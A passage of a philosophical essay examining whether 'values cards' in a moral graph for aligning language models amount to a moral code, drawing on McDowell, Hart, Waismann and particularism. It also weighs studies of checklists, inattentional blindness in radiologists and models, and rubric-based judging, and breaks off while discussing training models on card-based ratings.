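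But a values card would have to express this unity in about four lines. If the lines specify when honesty comes before tact, they are another set of rankings. If they don't, the reader has to work out the balance from a few phrases, much as McDowell's pupil has to understand an "and so on". Such a card may be very useful to someone who already has a sense of the balance. Chang says that people can resolve a conflict correctly without thinking of the comprehensive value. Her theory is about what makes the resolution right, while building the graph requires a method for finding it.

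Chang also warns against "Frankenstein" values, which people assemble from parts that don't belong together. Suppose someone must choose the best of three things: a corkscrew for its usefulness, an equation for its beauty and a plate of sea urchin sushi for its taste. They could declare that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but nothing would make that weighting right or wrong. GPT-4 could easily produce values of this kind, because the story prompts require it to say what two values were both really about, and a language model will nearly always produce an answer. The prompts first have it sort the cards into plausible groups, which should help. After that, the main protection is the vote, but the voters read a story in which the narrator has already discovered what the two values share.

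*Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* challenges Chang's case for her theory, including her claim that rival theories cannot deal with the unity of values. The graph could still work without the theory, since a card might balance two others well even if no deeper value explained why.

### Which context is it?

Anyone using the graph has to know which context they are in. In the Ritalin demonstration, GPT-4 wrote context strings based on the conversation so far, and the system matched them to strings on the links. The parent says the boy hates how the drug makes him feel and is bored at school. Later the parent doubts that much else is possible and feels overwhelmed because the teachers get angry when the boy doesn't take it.

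At least three contexts from the trial fit this conversation: the parent is in distress, the parent has a decision to make, and the boy's motivation is an issue. A model that picks distress might mainly offer comfort, one that picks the decision might go through the options, and one that picks motivation might ask what the boy enjoys. All three descriptions are true, so accuracy alone can't settle which one to use. Before the ranking can help, the model has to see which fact matters most at this point in the conversation. McDowell calls this the perception of salience.

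Chang reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. She separates which values matter in a situation from how those values compare. Suppose a professor enjoys talking to students but never considers what they need. His mistake is failing to see that their needs matter in the conversation, rather than giving those needs too little weight. Chang argues that knowing every fact about the universe would not be enough to know which values were at stake. PageRank can help to compare values within a context, but it cannot determine which context someone should be guided by.

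A defender could argue that if choosing a context takes moral judgement, nobody can apply the graph without moral judgement, so it does not codify an outlook in McDowell's sense. This is probably the best argument that the graph escapes his objection. But the need for judgement is hard to reconcile with the aim of letting people trace a reply back to the votes behind it. Anyone who checks the reply to the parent may find many votes for a certain card when someone is in distress, but none on whether to treat this conversation as one about distress. Klingefjord and colleagues say that language models are already good at identifying contexts, but they give no measurements.

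*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 language models dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the descriptions by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family or others close to the person. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

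The benefits had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people, the benefits had the smallest effect, about 8 points, and close relationships the largest, about 12. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did. The survey was small, stronger models have appeared since, and nobody in the study had to choose a context string. But the results suggest that a model can agree with people about a standard case and still differ from them about which new facts matter.

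Participants in the trial had little control over the contexts. A language model wrote them from the scenarios, and people saw them only when they voted on links. The participant who accepted the "Religious Adherence" card, "but only with fellow Christians", had effectively named a context for it. The graph can store such a condition, but the process gave the participant no direct way to add it. The card ended up in a part of the graph where the winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which concerns a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. A model could use that value with a Muslim or a Buddhist, which is what the participant had objected to.

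The trial offers some evidence that most people were more content than this. Participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that people endorse the winning value ahead of their own. But someone whose party loses an election can consider the result fair and still think the other party is worse. The question was also about a card's place in the graph, not about what a model should do in a particular conversation.

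### Can a value belong to a context and still apply elsewhere?

Klingefjord and colleagues want values that fit particular contexts, but they also want the cards to work in situations nobody has asked about. A narrow enough context would avoid McDowell's objection. "When the sister of a dead climber asks for details and the children are asleep" is hardly a general ranking, but it is useless for almost any other conversation. A broader context such as "When advising someone in distress" is much more useful, but the same breadth means it will cover both the widow and the sister.

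To test whether the cards generalise, the researchers showed participants cards from the scenario they had chosen and from the other two. Participants then picked the ones they thought wise to apply in their own scenario. They picked 38.2% of the cards from the same scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others. Cards written for one scenario, such as homework, therefore seemed to apply just as well to another, such as abortion.

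The card selection makes this result less impressive. The researchers started with 12 popular cards and 12 new ones, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed only the top six. A card from another scenario therefore appeared only if it resembled something the participant already cared about. The result suggests that people will accept a familiar value from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that cards generally work outside the scenario they came from. We would also see equal percentages if people had picked cards without thinking much about the scenario.

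Even if the cards generalise, they could still depend on context. Distress can occur in all three scenarios, so a card about distress might apply in all three and nowhere else. But the test compared scenarios rather than contexts, and it covered single cards, not judgements about which of two cards is wiser. Edelman and colleagues present generalisation to new situations mainly as a goal, and describe the wider family of methods that includes the cards as "still mostly theoretical".

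A better test would be to take two cards that people ranked for the context of distress in the abortion scenario and ask whether the ranking also holds for distressed parents. If McDowell is right, people would accept the ranking for some of those parents and reject it for others.

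## Does open wording escape the problem?

A ranking that suits only some distressed parents might do less harm if its top cards were worded loosely enough. Someone who attends to "PRECISE PHRASINGS" still has to decide what counts as precise when the listener is frightened or grieving. Perhaps a card that leaves this open leaves room for the judgement that McDowell thought nobody could write down.

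### Cats, gold and vehicles

Philosophers call this kind of openness open texture. The term comes from Friedrich Waismann's paper "Verifiability" (1945), which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). By their definition, a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines going next door to check that a cat is there. He sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Then the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead. It could be a very odd cat or a new species, and nothing anyone has said about cats so far determines which.

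Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it inconsistently, and a more precise rule would fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. People use "gold" much more consistently, but it still has open texture, because someone might discover a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new sort of radiation. No rule can exclude all such surprises in advance, because nobody knows where they will come from. They often arise when something people took for granted stops being true. For example, the meaning of "mother" was rarely unclear until one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child.

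H. L. A. Hart made open texture famous in law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is a harder case. Whoever applies the rule has to ask whether the toy resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter, and Hart says the answer is "in effect a choice", even when it is a reasonable one.

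Better drafting would not remove the need for such choices. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unformed. They have chosen quiet over cars, but they have never had to choose between quiet and children's fun. In McDowell's example, someone who writes a moral code may have had the right view all along and failed to express it, whereas Hart's lawmaker had no view about toy cars to express.

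### A rule with an uncertain edge

Hart argued that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Some lawyers had claimed that rules either bind "as fetters bind" or do not exist, which he called a false dilemma. If someone breaks a promise to visit a friend because they have to look after a person who is dangerously ill, everyone accepts the excuse, but there is still a rule about keeping promises. The rule against vehicles in the park keeps buses out even if it is unclear whether it covers toy cars. Every statute has uncertain cases like this, so having them cannot be enough to stop a text from being a code.

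The lines on "Honest Exchange" have clear cases too. When a friend asks about a diet, "I lost four kilos in three months" is a more precise phrasing than "it works wonders". But "it was like living with someone who counted my biscuits" is harder to classify, because it isn't literally precise yet may convey exactly what the speaker means. Asking the friend what they have already tried is clearly an "opening", but a long silence might be one or might come across as a reproach.

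Most of these doubts are closer to vagueness, because a rule about metaphors or silences could settle them. The cards also have open texture. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that AI models already face situations no human has faced, such as talking with hundreds of millions of people. The fourth line of the card assumes a partner with "knowledge and experience" to share. If a model is talking to software that is booking a dentist's appointment for its owner, the line doesn't determine what would count as an opening.

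Neither kind of openness helps with the climber's visit to the widow, because a complete account of her husband's death would plainly "paint a full picture". Open wording leaves room for judgement about what qualifies as a full picture or a precise phrasing, but Dancy's objection is about whether painting a full picture counts for or against giving the account.

### Auditing and judgement

Klingefjord and colleagues also have a reason to limit how open the cards' wording is. They say that the format makes it "relatively easy" to determine which reply best follows a value, and which value a reply used. Suppose two people audit the same reply with the same card and reach the same verdict. If they agree because a line on the card is definite enough to settle the question, the line codifies at least that much. If the line is open and they agree because both have a good sense of what a grieving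 person needs, McDowell has nothing to object to, but the judgement that decided the verdict is not written on the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues rejected the second option, in which a developer asks a model to check its answers against a word like "good" or "wise" and leaves the rest to what the model implicitly knows. They write that this "could work", but object that nobody would then know the model's values or be able to ensure that they were the best ones and not just average ones. They also criticise constitutions for AI models because people can interpret the principles in many ways. They would find it hard to defend their own policies as open, because they call them "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

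Waismann's distinction would make the two claims consistent. "Gold" is neither nebulous nor ambiguous, yet it has open texture. But that kind of open texture matters only in cases nobody foresaw. In everyday conversations, a line that was open only in the way "gold" is would be about as definite as the park rule.

Hart's account of legal standards gives a better reason to doubt the dilemma. He describes areas of life that vary too much for rules about specific actions, where the law uses a general standard instead. Drivers, for example, must take "due care". That usually includes stopping, looking and listening where there is traffic, but these may not be enough, and the delay may be too dangerous if a passenger is bleeding to death. Each driver has to strike a balance. Courts audit drivers' behaviour by this standard and may decide that a driver got the balance wrong, and some cases are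 beyond dispute. So a line can be definite enough to audit by and still need judgement every time.

This works, but Hart acknowledges that it has drawbacks. People may learn what due care required of them only after they have failed to take it, and a court that decides a hard case adds something that was not in the words "due care". Someone who audits a model's reply by "PRECISE PHRASINGS" is in a similar position, because they are partly comparing the model's judgement with their own. If the two agree, that is some evidence that the model judged well, but it doesn't show that the card guided it. Anyone who wants to trace a reply to the card alone still faces the dilemma.

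### Principles that allow for exceptions

Philosophers have also looked for general statements that give definite guidance without claiming to hold in every case. One approach is to list all the exceptions. McKeever and Ridge argue that the list must be finite, because people with limited minds could not otherwise know that a reason was undefeated. Väyrynen replies in *Moral Particularism* (2011) that they still need to explain why the limits of our knowledge should limit how complicated moral facts are. In *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (2014), Hicks describes a minimal particularism that denies that the list is finite, holding that a full statement of when a feature counts a certain way would have to mention infinitely many facts.

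Richard Holton's proposal needs no such list. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), he accepts that for any principle, we can think of some further fact that would reverse its verdict. But a fact that could have reversed a verdict may simply be absent. Holton therefore adds a clause, "that's it", meaning that no other true principle, together with the facts, overrides the ones in the argument:

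- This is a killing.
- If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
- That's it.
- So you shouldn't do this.

If the killing is in self-defence, the third line is false and the argument fails, but nobody has to amend the principle. Holton calls the resulting view principled particularism. He accepts that every true moral verdict follows from the facts and some finite set of true principles, but he denies that any single finite set is enough for all the verdicts. He compares this to Gödel's result that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, even though each truth follows from some set of axioms.

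Holton has to keep the "that's it" clause from becoming trivial. Take the bad principle "if something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it". Someone could add "and grass is green" to the opposite, correct principle, and an argument using this longer principle would technically override one using the bad principle. "That's it" would then never be true for the bad principle, so no case could show that principle to be false. Holton replies that a genuine principle contains no idle clauses, though he admits that the details need working out.

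A card line in Holton's form might read "if details would give a full picture, and that's it, include them". This would be right for the coroner. For the widow, the climber would have to see that "that's it" was false. An auditor could therefore see exactly which premise to question, but deciding whether it is true takes all the moral judgement that McDowell described. Holton accepts that such principles do little to help people find out what to do, and thinks their main use is in justifying a verdict.

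In *Defeasibility And The Normative Grasp Of Context* (2004), Lance and Little describe defeasible generalisations, such as the one about fish eggs, as "essentially exception-laden, yet genuinely explanatory", and analyse them in terms of privileged conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their view allows for more kinds of exception than Holton's does, because a generalisation can also fail to apply when its point is lost. For example, anglers swapping tall stories about the one that got away have no reason to be precise about the fish, rather than a reason that a weightier duty overrides.

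### Stating the point of a rule

In Väyrynen (2009), *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, the principle itself explains what would make an exception permissible, so people can grasp it without learning a list of exceptions. "Breaking promises is wrong, except when it is not" would be useless because it explains nothing. Väyrynen's survey gives inequality as a more promising example. Perhaps a policy that increases inequality is bad when and because the result is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. If so, the same explanation shows why inequality may be harmless when those with less chose it, or when it leaves everyone better off.

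The first line of "Honest Exchange" comes close to this. It is a request for precise phrasings "so we can engage with my actual intended meaning". A lawyer's twelve-clause sentence may be precise, but it doesn't serve that purpose if the friend can't follow it, and a reader can work out this exception without being told.

Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that even plain cases depend on purposes in this way. He asked Hart about patriots who want to put a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but as Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without considering the rule's purpose. Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes the core of a rule. A card line that includes its own purpose gives the reader some of what he thought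 the words leave out.

The second line does worse. It calls for details that "do justice to the intricacies of the topic", and a full account of the accident would do that and still hurt the widow. A hedge of this kind covers an exception only if the writer has correctly identified why the consideration matters. "DETAILS that help the other person understand what they want to know" would cover the widow, but not her sister-in-law, who wants to hear everything while the children are in the room, because the concern in that case is for the children.

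Of the forms discussed so far, a typical card line most resembles a hedged principle without its verdict. It names a consideration and sometimes gives the point of attending to it. Väyrynen notes that a principle must at least be expressible as something people can accept or deny, and people cannot accept or deny a noun phrase. But readers can easily supply "counts in favour" for the eleven lines that already lean one way. They could then add either "but other things may outweigh it" or "unless something overrides it". The choice may not matter much, since Knoks's results from formal models of both kinds of principle suggest that they are closer than they appear.

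### Honest and cruel

Some lines also contain words such as "genuine" and "loyalty", which both describe something and usually judge it. Philosophers call these terms thick. Kirchin (2003), *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument*, gives the example of a man called Pete. We learn very little about what Pete is like if we hear that he is good, but we learn more if we hear that he is honest, and we normally take that as praise too.

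David McNaughton and Piers Rawling are particularists about non-moral features, such as whether an act gives pleasure, but they think important thick features, such as justice, always count the same way. They say this "counting" is central to justice being a thick concept, whereas a feature like redness might matter morally only once in a while. Roger Crisp, who also defends this view, says that if someone shows that an action is just, nobody can go on to ask whether there is any ground for doing it.

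Dancy disagrees. His main example is the torturer's brow, but he also thinks that a cruel response may be "exactly the one called for". Kirchin offers the case of someone who needs to be taught a lesson through distress. Defenders of McNaughton and Rawling's view can say that a person who rightly does something cruel will still regret the cruelty, which suggests that the cruelty counted against the act. Kirchin accepts this for some cases but sees no reason to accept it for all. However, if the distress were no flaw in the act, many of us would call the act stern rather than cruel. Dancy's examples are therefore less convincing for thick terms than for details or pleasure.

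If thick features do always count the same way, a thick word can succeed where a more specific line fails. The climber who truthfully tells the widow that he was there, and then stops, is honest. "Be honest" rightly lets him stop there, but "DETAILS that paint a full picture" would wrongly push him to say more. The thick word helps only because he already knows what honesty requires, though, and Klingefjord and colleagues gave up single words because people understand them so differently.

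Cullity, in his symposium with Holton, summarises an idea from McDowell and Dancy that would explain the trade-off. They think evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that no finite list of plain descriptions picks out, for example, all and only the honest actions. If they are right, replacing "honest" with "phrasings" and "details" will make a card easier to audit but a worse fit for honesty. Cullity remarks that it is hard to see how anyone could prove that no such list is possible, and he reads McDowell and Dancy as relying on the fact that we don't have one.

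### Does the rule-following argument prove too much?

The worry about wording may be unnecessary. McDowell argued that even following the instruction "add 2" depends on shared responses. If depending on shared responses makes a sentence open, then every sentence is open, and no set of sentences could be a code, including a values card.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this as a problem for particularists. If Wittgenstein's argument supports particularism, it does so wherever people apply concepts, so morality is no longer special. The argument would also pose little threat to traditional theories. If Kant's categorical imperative were no more open than a basic rule of logic, the entry says, "Kantians could sleep easily." Likewise, the "Honest Exchange" card, the park rule and "add 2" all depend on shared responses, so that dependence cannot be what makes a card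 different from a code.

This dependence on shared responses differs from open texture, though the two are easily confused, partly because they have a common source. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces Waismann's concept to Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had been able to read. "Add 2" depends on shared responses even at steps that nobody doubts, while open texture shows up where people don't know what to say. Hart accepts both ideas. He says that plain cases are the familiar ones in which people generally agree about whether a word applies, and that rules for interpreting rules need interpretation themselves. He still thinks that a rule banning vehicles from the park applies to a bus.

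The objection does little damage to McDowell, because his claim about moral outlooks does not rest on the number series. In Cullity's summary, the argument's first conclusion is only that we have no reason to expect principles behind our moral verdicts, which leaves open whether there are any. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to defend the cards by saying that all language is open.

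Sentences do differ in the kind of agreement they depend on. People need only some arithmetic to agree on 1002, and only ordinary knowledge to agree that a bus is a vehicle. To agree on whether an answer "does justice to" a man's death, they need to share some moral sense. By this measure, "PRECISE PHRASINGS" is much closer than "do justice to" to the plain cases of the park rule.

Hart also noticed that even a loosely worded rule will "limit the features demanding attention", and will do so more closely than an example would, including in unclear cases. A boy who watches his father take off his hat in church may wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he does it or where he puts the hat, while a boy who has heard "every man must take off his hat" only has to think about the hat. The climber can read "precise" and "full" generously, but nothing in the four lines on his card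 is about whether the widow wants to hear more.

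## Does working from a written list make people or models miss what is not on it?

If the climber's card has no line about what the widow wants to hear, it might have no effect on whether he notices her wishes. But it might also make him worse at noticing them. He could be so busy checking that his account is full and precise that he keeps talking after she says she has heard enough. Murdoch's view of attention suggests this worry. A list directs people to kinds of things that someone chose beforehand, and may hide the particular person or fact in front of them.

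To test whether a list makes people miss what is not on it, researchers have to compare people with and without a list in cases where the list omits something important. None of the studies below used values cards, but some studies of medicine, university marking and language models come close to this comparison.

### The gorilla and the breast mass

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe gave 24 radiologists five chest scans each and asked them to look for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla was 48 times larger than the average nodule, yet 20 of the 24 didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view while attending to another task.

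In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists would notice something they ought to report, unlike a gorilla, which they have no reason to expect. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across. Thirty-three of them (66%) missed the mass. Years of experience did not predict who saw it, although Dancy thinks that experienced judges have something better than a list.

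Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists, who had a list of possible findings to tick, including a breast mass. Only one missed the mass. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the second worked online with only two scans and the radiologists were not randomly assigned. Still, the gap is very large, and it partly favours lists, since the group that did better had the longer list. Neither group read the scan without instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether a short list is worse than none.

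Some studies of surgery do compare people with and without an aid. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver. Those with an on-screen overlay outlining arteries and nerves steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either of two unexpected things, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary display.

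This result fits the worry, but a later study of 73 surgeons and residents watching a video found no such effect. About a quarter of them noticed a stray swab, with or without an overlay. Busier participants missed it more often. Only 3 of the 39 who had to count instrument movements saw the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. If the same is true of cards, the danger depends on how much effort it takes to use one. Even a four-line card may be hard to keep in mind while talking to someone who has just lost her husband.

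### Lists of possible diagnoses

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, came closest to the comparison needed to test whether a list makes people miss what is not on it. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different ways of diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

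| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 |
| No list, but told to write down possibilities | 53% | 65 |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| List that left it out | 43% | 68 |

The list clearly helped when it contained the answer. When it didn't, students did slightly worse than those with no list, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, the estimate ranged from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 49% to 43%, a study would need about 1,100 independent answers in each group. This study had 87 answers from students using an incomplete list and 180 from students with no list, so it neither confirms nor rules out that a list makes people miss what is not on it.

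Students whose list left out the right diagnosis were more confident in their answers than students with no list, though they were no more accurate. This is worrying because people who feel sure may be less inclined to look again as M did. But these students ordered about as many tests as the others and spent over a minute longer on each patient, so the list doesn't seem to have made them stop looking.

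Even if the drop was real, the list would still help on average if it contained the answer in more than about 19% of cases, since it gained 26 points when it contained the answer and lost 6 when it didn't. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a values card. An average also counts every mistake equally, and some of the mistakes a card causes could be much worse than the ones it prevents.

Other studies of diagnostic checklists have found mixed results. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues) searched the literature up to February 2022 and found 14 studies that measured the effect on diagnosis. Seven showed an improvement, six did not, and one was mixed. Six of the 14 were randomised trials, and only two of those found a benefit. In one of the two, doctors reading X-rays with several abnormalities found 50.1% of the abnormalities with a checklist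 and 41.9% without. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies and estimated that such tools can bring small gains in accuracy.

Later trials also disagree. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, 31 paediatricians read heart traces no better with a checklist than without one. In *NECKCHECK PROJECT*, ear, nose and throat specialists reading throat cancer scans agreed with radiologists much more closely with a checklist (0.66) than without one (0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of this research measures whether checklists help overall, so a checklist could still count as a success if people using it found more of what was on it and less of everything else.

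*Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes a four-part diagnostic checklist called TWED, in which the W prompts doctors to ask "What else?" This is rather like putting McDowell's "and so on" on the list. A line like this reminds people that something may be missing, but they still have to find it. Al-Khafaji and colleagues report that participants in one study scored 18.5 out of 50 on a set of cases with TWED, against 12.5 without it, but that a similar study found no improvement.

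### Noticing what one may not count

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, drew on conversations with university teachers about how they mark. He reports that teachers who mark essays by a fixed list of criteria sometimes find that an essay's overall quality doesn't match its scores. In some cases they can say exactly why, because something "crucial to the judgment" is not on the list. But they have promised students to use only the listed criteria, so they cannot openly count it.

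Sadler argues that a longer list would not solve this. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, and he once collected more than 50 without exhausting the possibilities. He proposes counting a list as good enough only if nobody can find an outstanding essay that doesn't excel on every criterion, or an essay that is strong on every criterion but not very good. The second half of this test suits values cards well. The "Honest Exchange" card would fail it if someone could write a precise, detailed and modest reply, full of openings for the other person, that was still the wrong thing to say to the widow.

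Sadler's markers notice what the list leaves out, and either ignore it or quietly adjust the other scores until the total seems right. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, found something similar when they asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while marking. The lecturers judged each essay as a whole. Many never used the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to check or justify a grade.

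This is reassuring, since it suggests that a list doesn't easily take over an experienced person's judgement. But a model that works as these lecturers do could reach its reply in some other way and then cite whichever lines fit, in which case the cards would not make its decisions traceable.

### Can models find what matters by themselves?

A list is more useful to someone who would otherwise miss a lot. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well six language models pick out the morally relevant facts of a case. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and lay people answered questions about 12 published moral cases, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the lay people at identifying the relevant facts, and none did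 worse.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and removed wording that might give the relevant ones away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts, while the other three models did about as well. The researchers estimated that Claude's answer would beat a lay person's about 53% of the time on the published cases and about 41% on the new ones. Once the models had identified some facts, they gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

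The drop may not be due only to the irrelevant facts. The models could have seen the published cases in training, but not the new ones. The researchers also picked the best of several lay answers to each case and had GPT-4o, one of the tested models, edit the new cases. Newer models have since replaced all six and may well do better. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites the study as a way to measure moral competence, but proposes a measure that doesn't depend on comparing models with people.

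If models find it hard to pick out what matters, that is a reason to give them cards. But it also makes an incomplete card riskier, because a model that relies on the card is less likely to make up for what is missing.

### Models with a narrow task

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested four models for inattentional blindness. He wrote 64 short radiology reports, each mentioning a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned that problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

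None of the models mentioned the danger when told to report only the nodule, but that may show only that they follow instructions. The request for a work-up is a better test, because a good doctor who received it would still mention a collapsed lung. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following an instruction. However, he measured what the models reported, and a model may detect something that it leaves out of its answer.

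The effect also varied widely across seven models, from almost no omission to complete omission, and one leading model reliably reported the danger despite the narrow task. In a smaller test with 24 cases, a second model with an open-ended brief restored every finding that the first had left out. Developers could use cards in the same way, having one model use the card to write a reply and a second model, without the card, check the reply for omissions.

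A card is much broader than a request about a nodule. An item like "OPENINGS I can create for my conversation partner" could lead a model to ask the widow what she wants to know. Shin also compared a narrow instruction with a broad one, not with no instruction, so his results are better evidence about how to word a card than about whether to use one.

### Models that judge by a list

There is more research on models that use sets of written criteria, called rubrics, to judge other models' answers. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took good answers to medical questions and inserted a single serious error into each. Often the score did not change. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose. The rubrics worked best when they named the specific fact that was wrong, and worst with errors their writers had not anticipated.

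In another part of the study, Qwen3-14B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4.1 scored 490 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The judges did better and differed less with a very specific rubric than with a general one, where the result depended heavily on how capable the judge was. When the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts, the share of difficult pairs in which both answers got the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%. As *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out, a judge cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. None of these comparisons includes a judge without a rubric, so they show that a rubric can miss things but not that it makes a model miss them.

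*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) compares models' evaluations with and without a checklist and finds that checklists don't always improve them. But judging without a checklist has its own problems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that models that give a single overall score are easily swayed by features unrelated to quality.

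Whether criteria are written as a list may matter little. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude models judged reports using six handwritten checks. They caught every flaw and passed at least 95% of the correct reports, whether the checks were presented as a checklist or as a paragraph. On a different set of answers, going from three checks to ten increased the share of bad answers caught by at most 4 percentage points, but reduced the share of good answers passed by 36 points. The same could happen to a card's owner who adds a line after every mistake.

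*Time to REFLECT* (2026) suggests judging research reports both piece by piece and as a whole. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found missing evidence more easily when they judged a report piece by piece, but they were better at noticing that it had drifted off topic when they judged it as a whole. The pieces were steps and passages rather than criteria. Still, a reply to the widow could be wrong as a whole even if every line in it were fine.

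### Is missing something the right comparison?

The medical studies are about people who fail to see or report a fact, so they apply more directly to the widow, who says what she wants, than to D. A breast mass is there whether or not anyone looks for it, and radiologists agree on what to call it once they see it. A friend's needs may be much less clear. M saw everything D did but mistakenly described it as rudeness, and an eye tracker would not have detected that mistake.

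A card could still contribute to M's kind of mistake. Suppose a man thinks his new flatmate is being cold and asks how to tell him so honestly. A reader using the "Honest Exchange" card might help him phrase the complaint precisely without ever considering whether "cold" is the right word.

### An experiment with cards

The design that Kämmer and colleagues used would work well for values cards, with long, cluttered cases like those in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues. People and current models would write replies to the same messages in one of four conditions:

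- They have no card, only an instruction to think carefully about the reply.
- They have a card with a line that covers the decisive fact.
- They have a card with no such line.
- They have that incomplete card with an extra line, "anything else here that matters".

A colleague might send a long message asking for honest comments on her talk and mention halfway through that she goes on stage in ten minutes. None of the four lines of "Honest Exchange" is about timing, so someone working through them could send her a full and precise critique that she has no time to use. Similarly, the man with the cold flatmate might mention that the flatmate answers only when people speak to him from the right. The flatmate is probably deaf in one ear, and the man needs a better description of him rather than a better way to complain.

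The researchers would first have to establish which fact in each message is decisive. They could write a second version of the message without that fact, and keep only the cases where an independent panel agrees that the best reply changes. Judges who don't know which participants had a card would then score the replies. Participants would reply before reporting how confident they were and what they had noticed, because asking earlier would prompt them to look. Some participants should use a card from their own interview and others a card from a stranger's, since people may remember what their own card leaves out.

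If the worry is right, people with the incomplete card will do worse than people with no card. If they do equally well, the card is merely incomplete, as McDowell would expect, and developers can weigh its gaps against its benefits. The researchers should report the two kinds of case separately, because an incomplete card might not affect whether people notice the ten minutes but still make them more likely to accept that the flatmate is cold.

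## Does training a model on the cards turn them into a code?

Someone who relied on a card and accepted that the flatmate was cold could still put the card away and think again. Training a model on the card changes the model, and the effects carry over into conversations where nobody is looking at the card. Training also requires a number for each reply, which no card contains.

### From a card to a score

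Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later research, but they outline how it could work. A developer collects user messages and has a model write replies. For each message, a language model identifies the moral context, and the developer looks up the card that ranks highest in that context. People or another language model then rate how well each reply follows the card. In the usual method, the developer trains a reward model to predict such ratings as a single number, then adjusts the original model so that it writes replies that score higher. The steps repeat with each new reply because a different card may apply as the conversation changes, for example if a user who began by asking for advice starts to panic.

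The card's wording stays the same, but its use changes when rating begins. The climber can read "DETAILS that paint a full picture", think about the details, and decide to leave them out, but a rater has to judge a reply on its details, and a reply that leaves them out will probably do badly.

Suppose the climber asks a model to draft his answer to the widow. The short draft tells her truthfully that he was with her husband, and stops. The full draft goes on to describe the fall. A rater might score the two drafts from 1 to 5 on each line of "Honest Exchange" like this:

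| Line | Short draft | Full draft |
|---|---|---|
| Precise phrasings | 5 | 5 |
| Details | 1 | 5 |
| Limits of one's knowledge | 3 | 4 |
| Openings for the other person | 4 | 3 |
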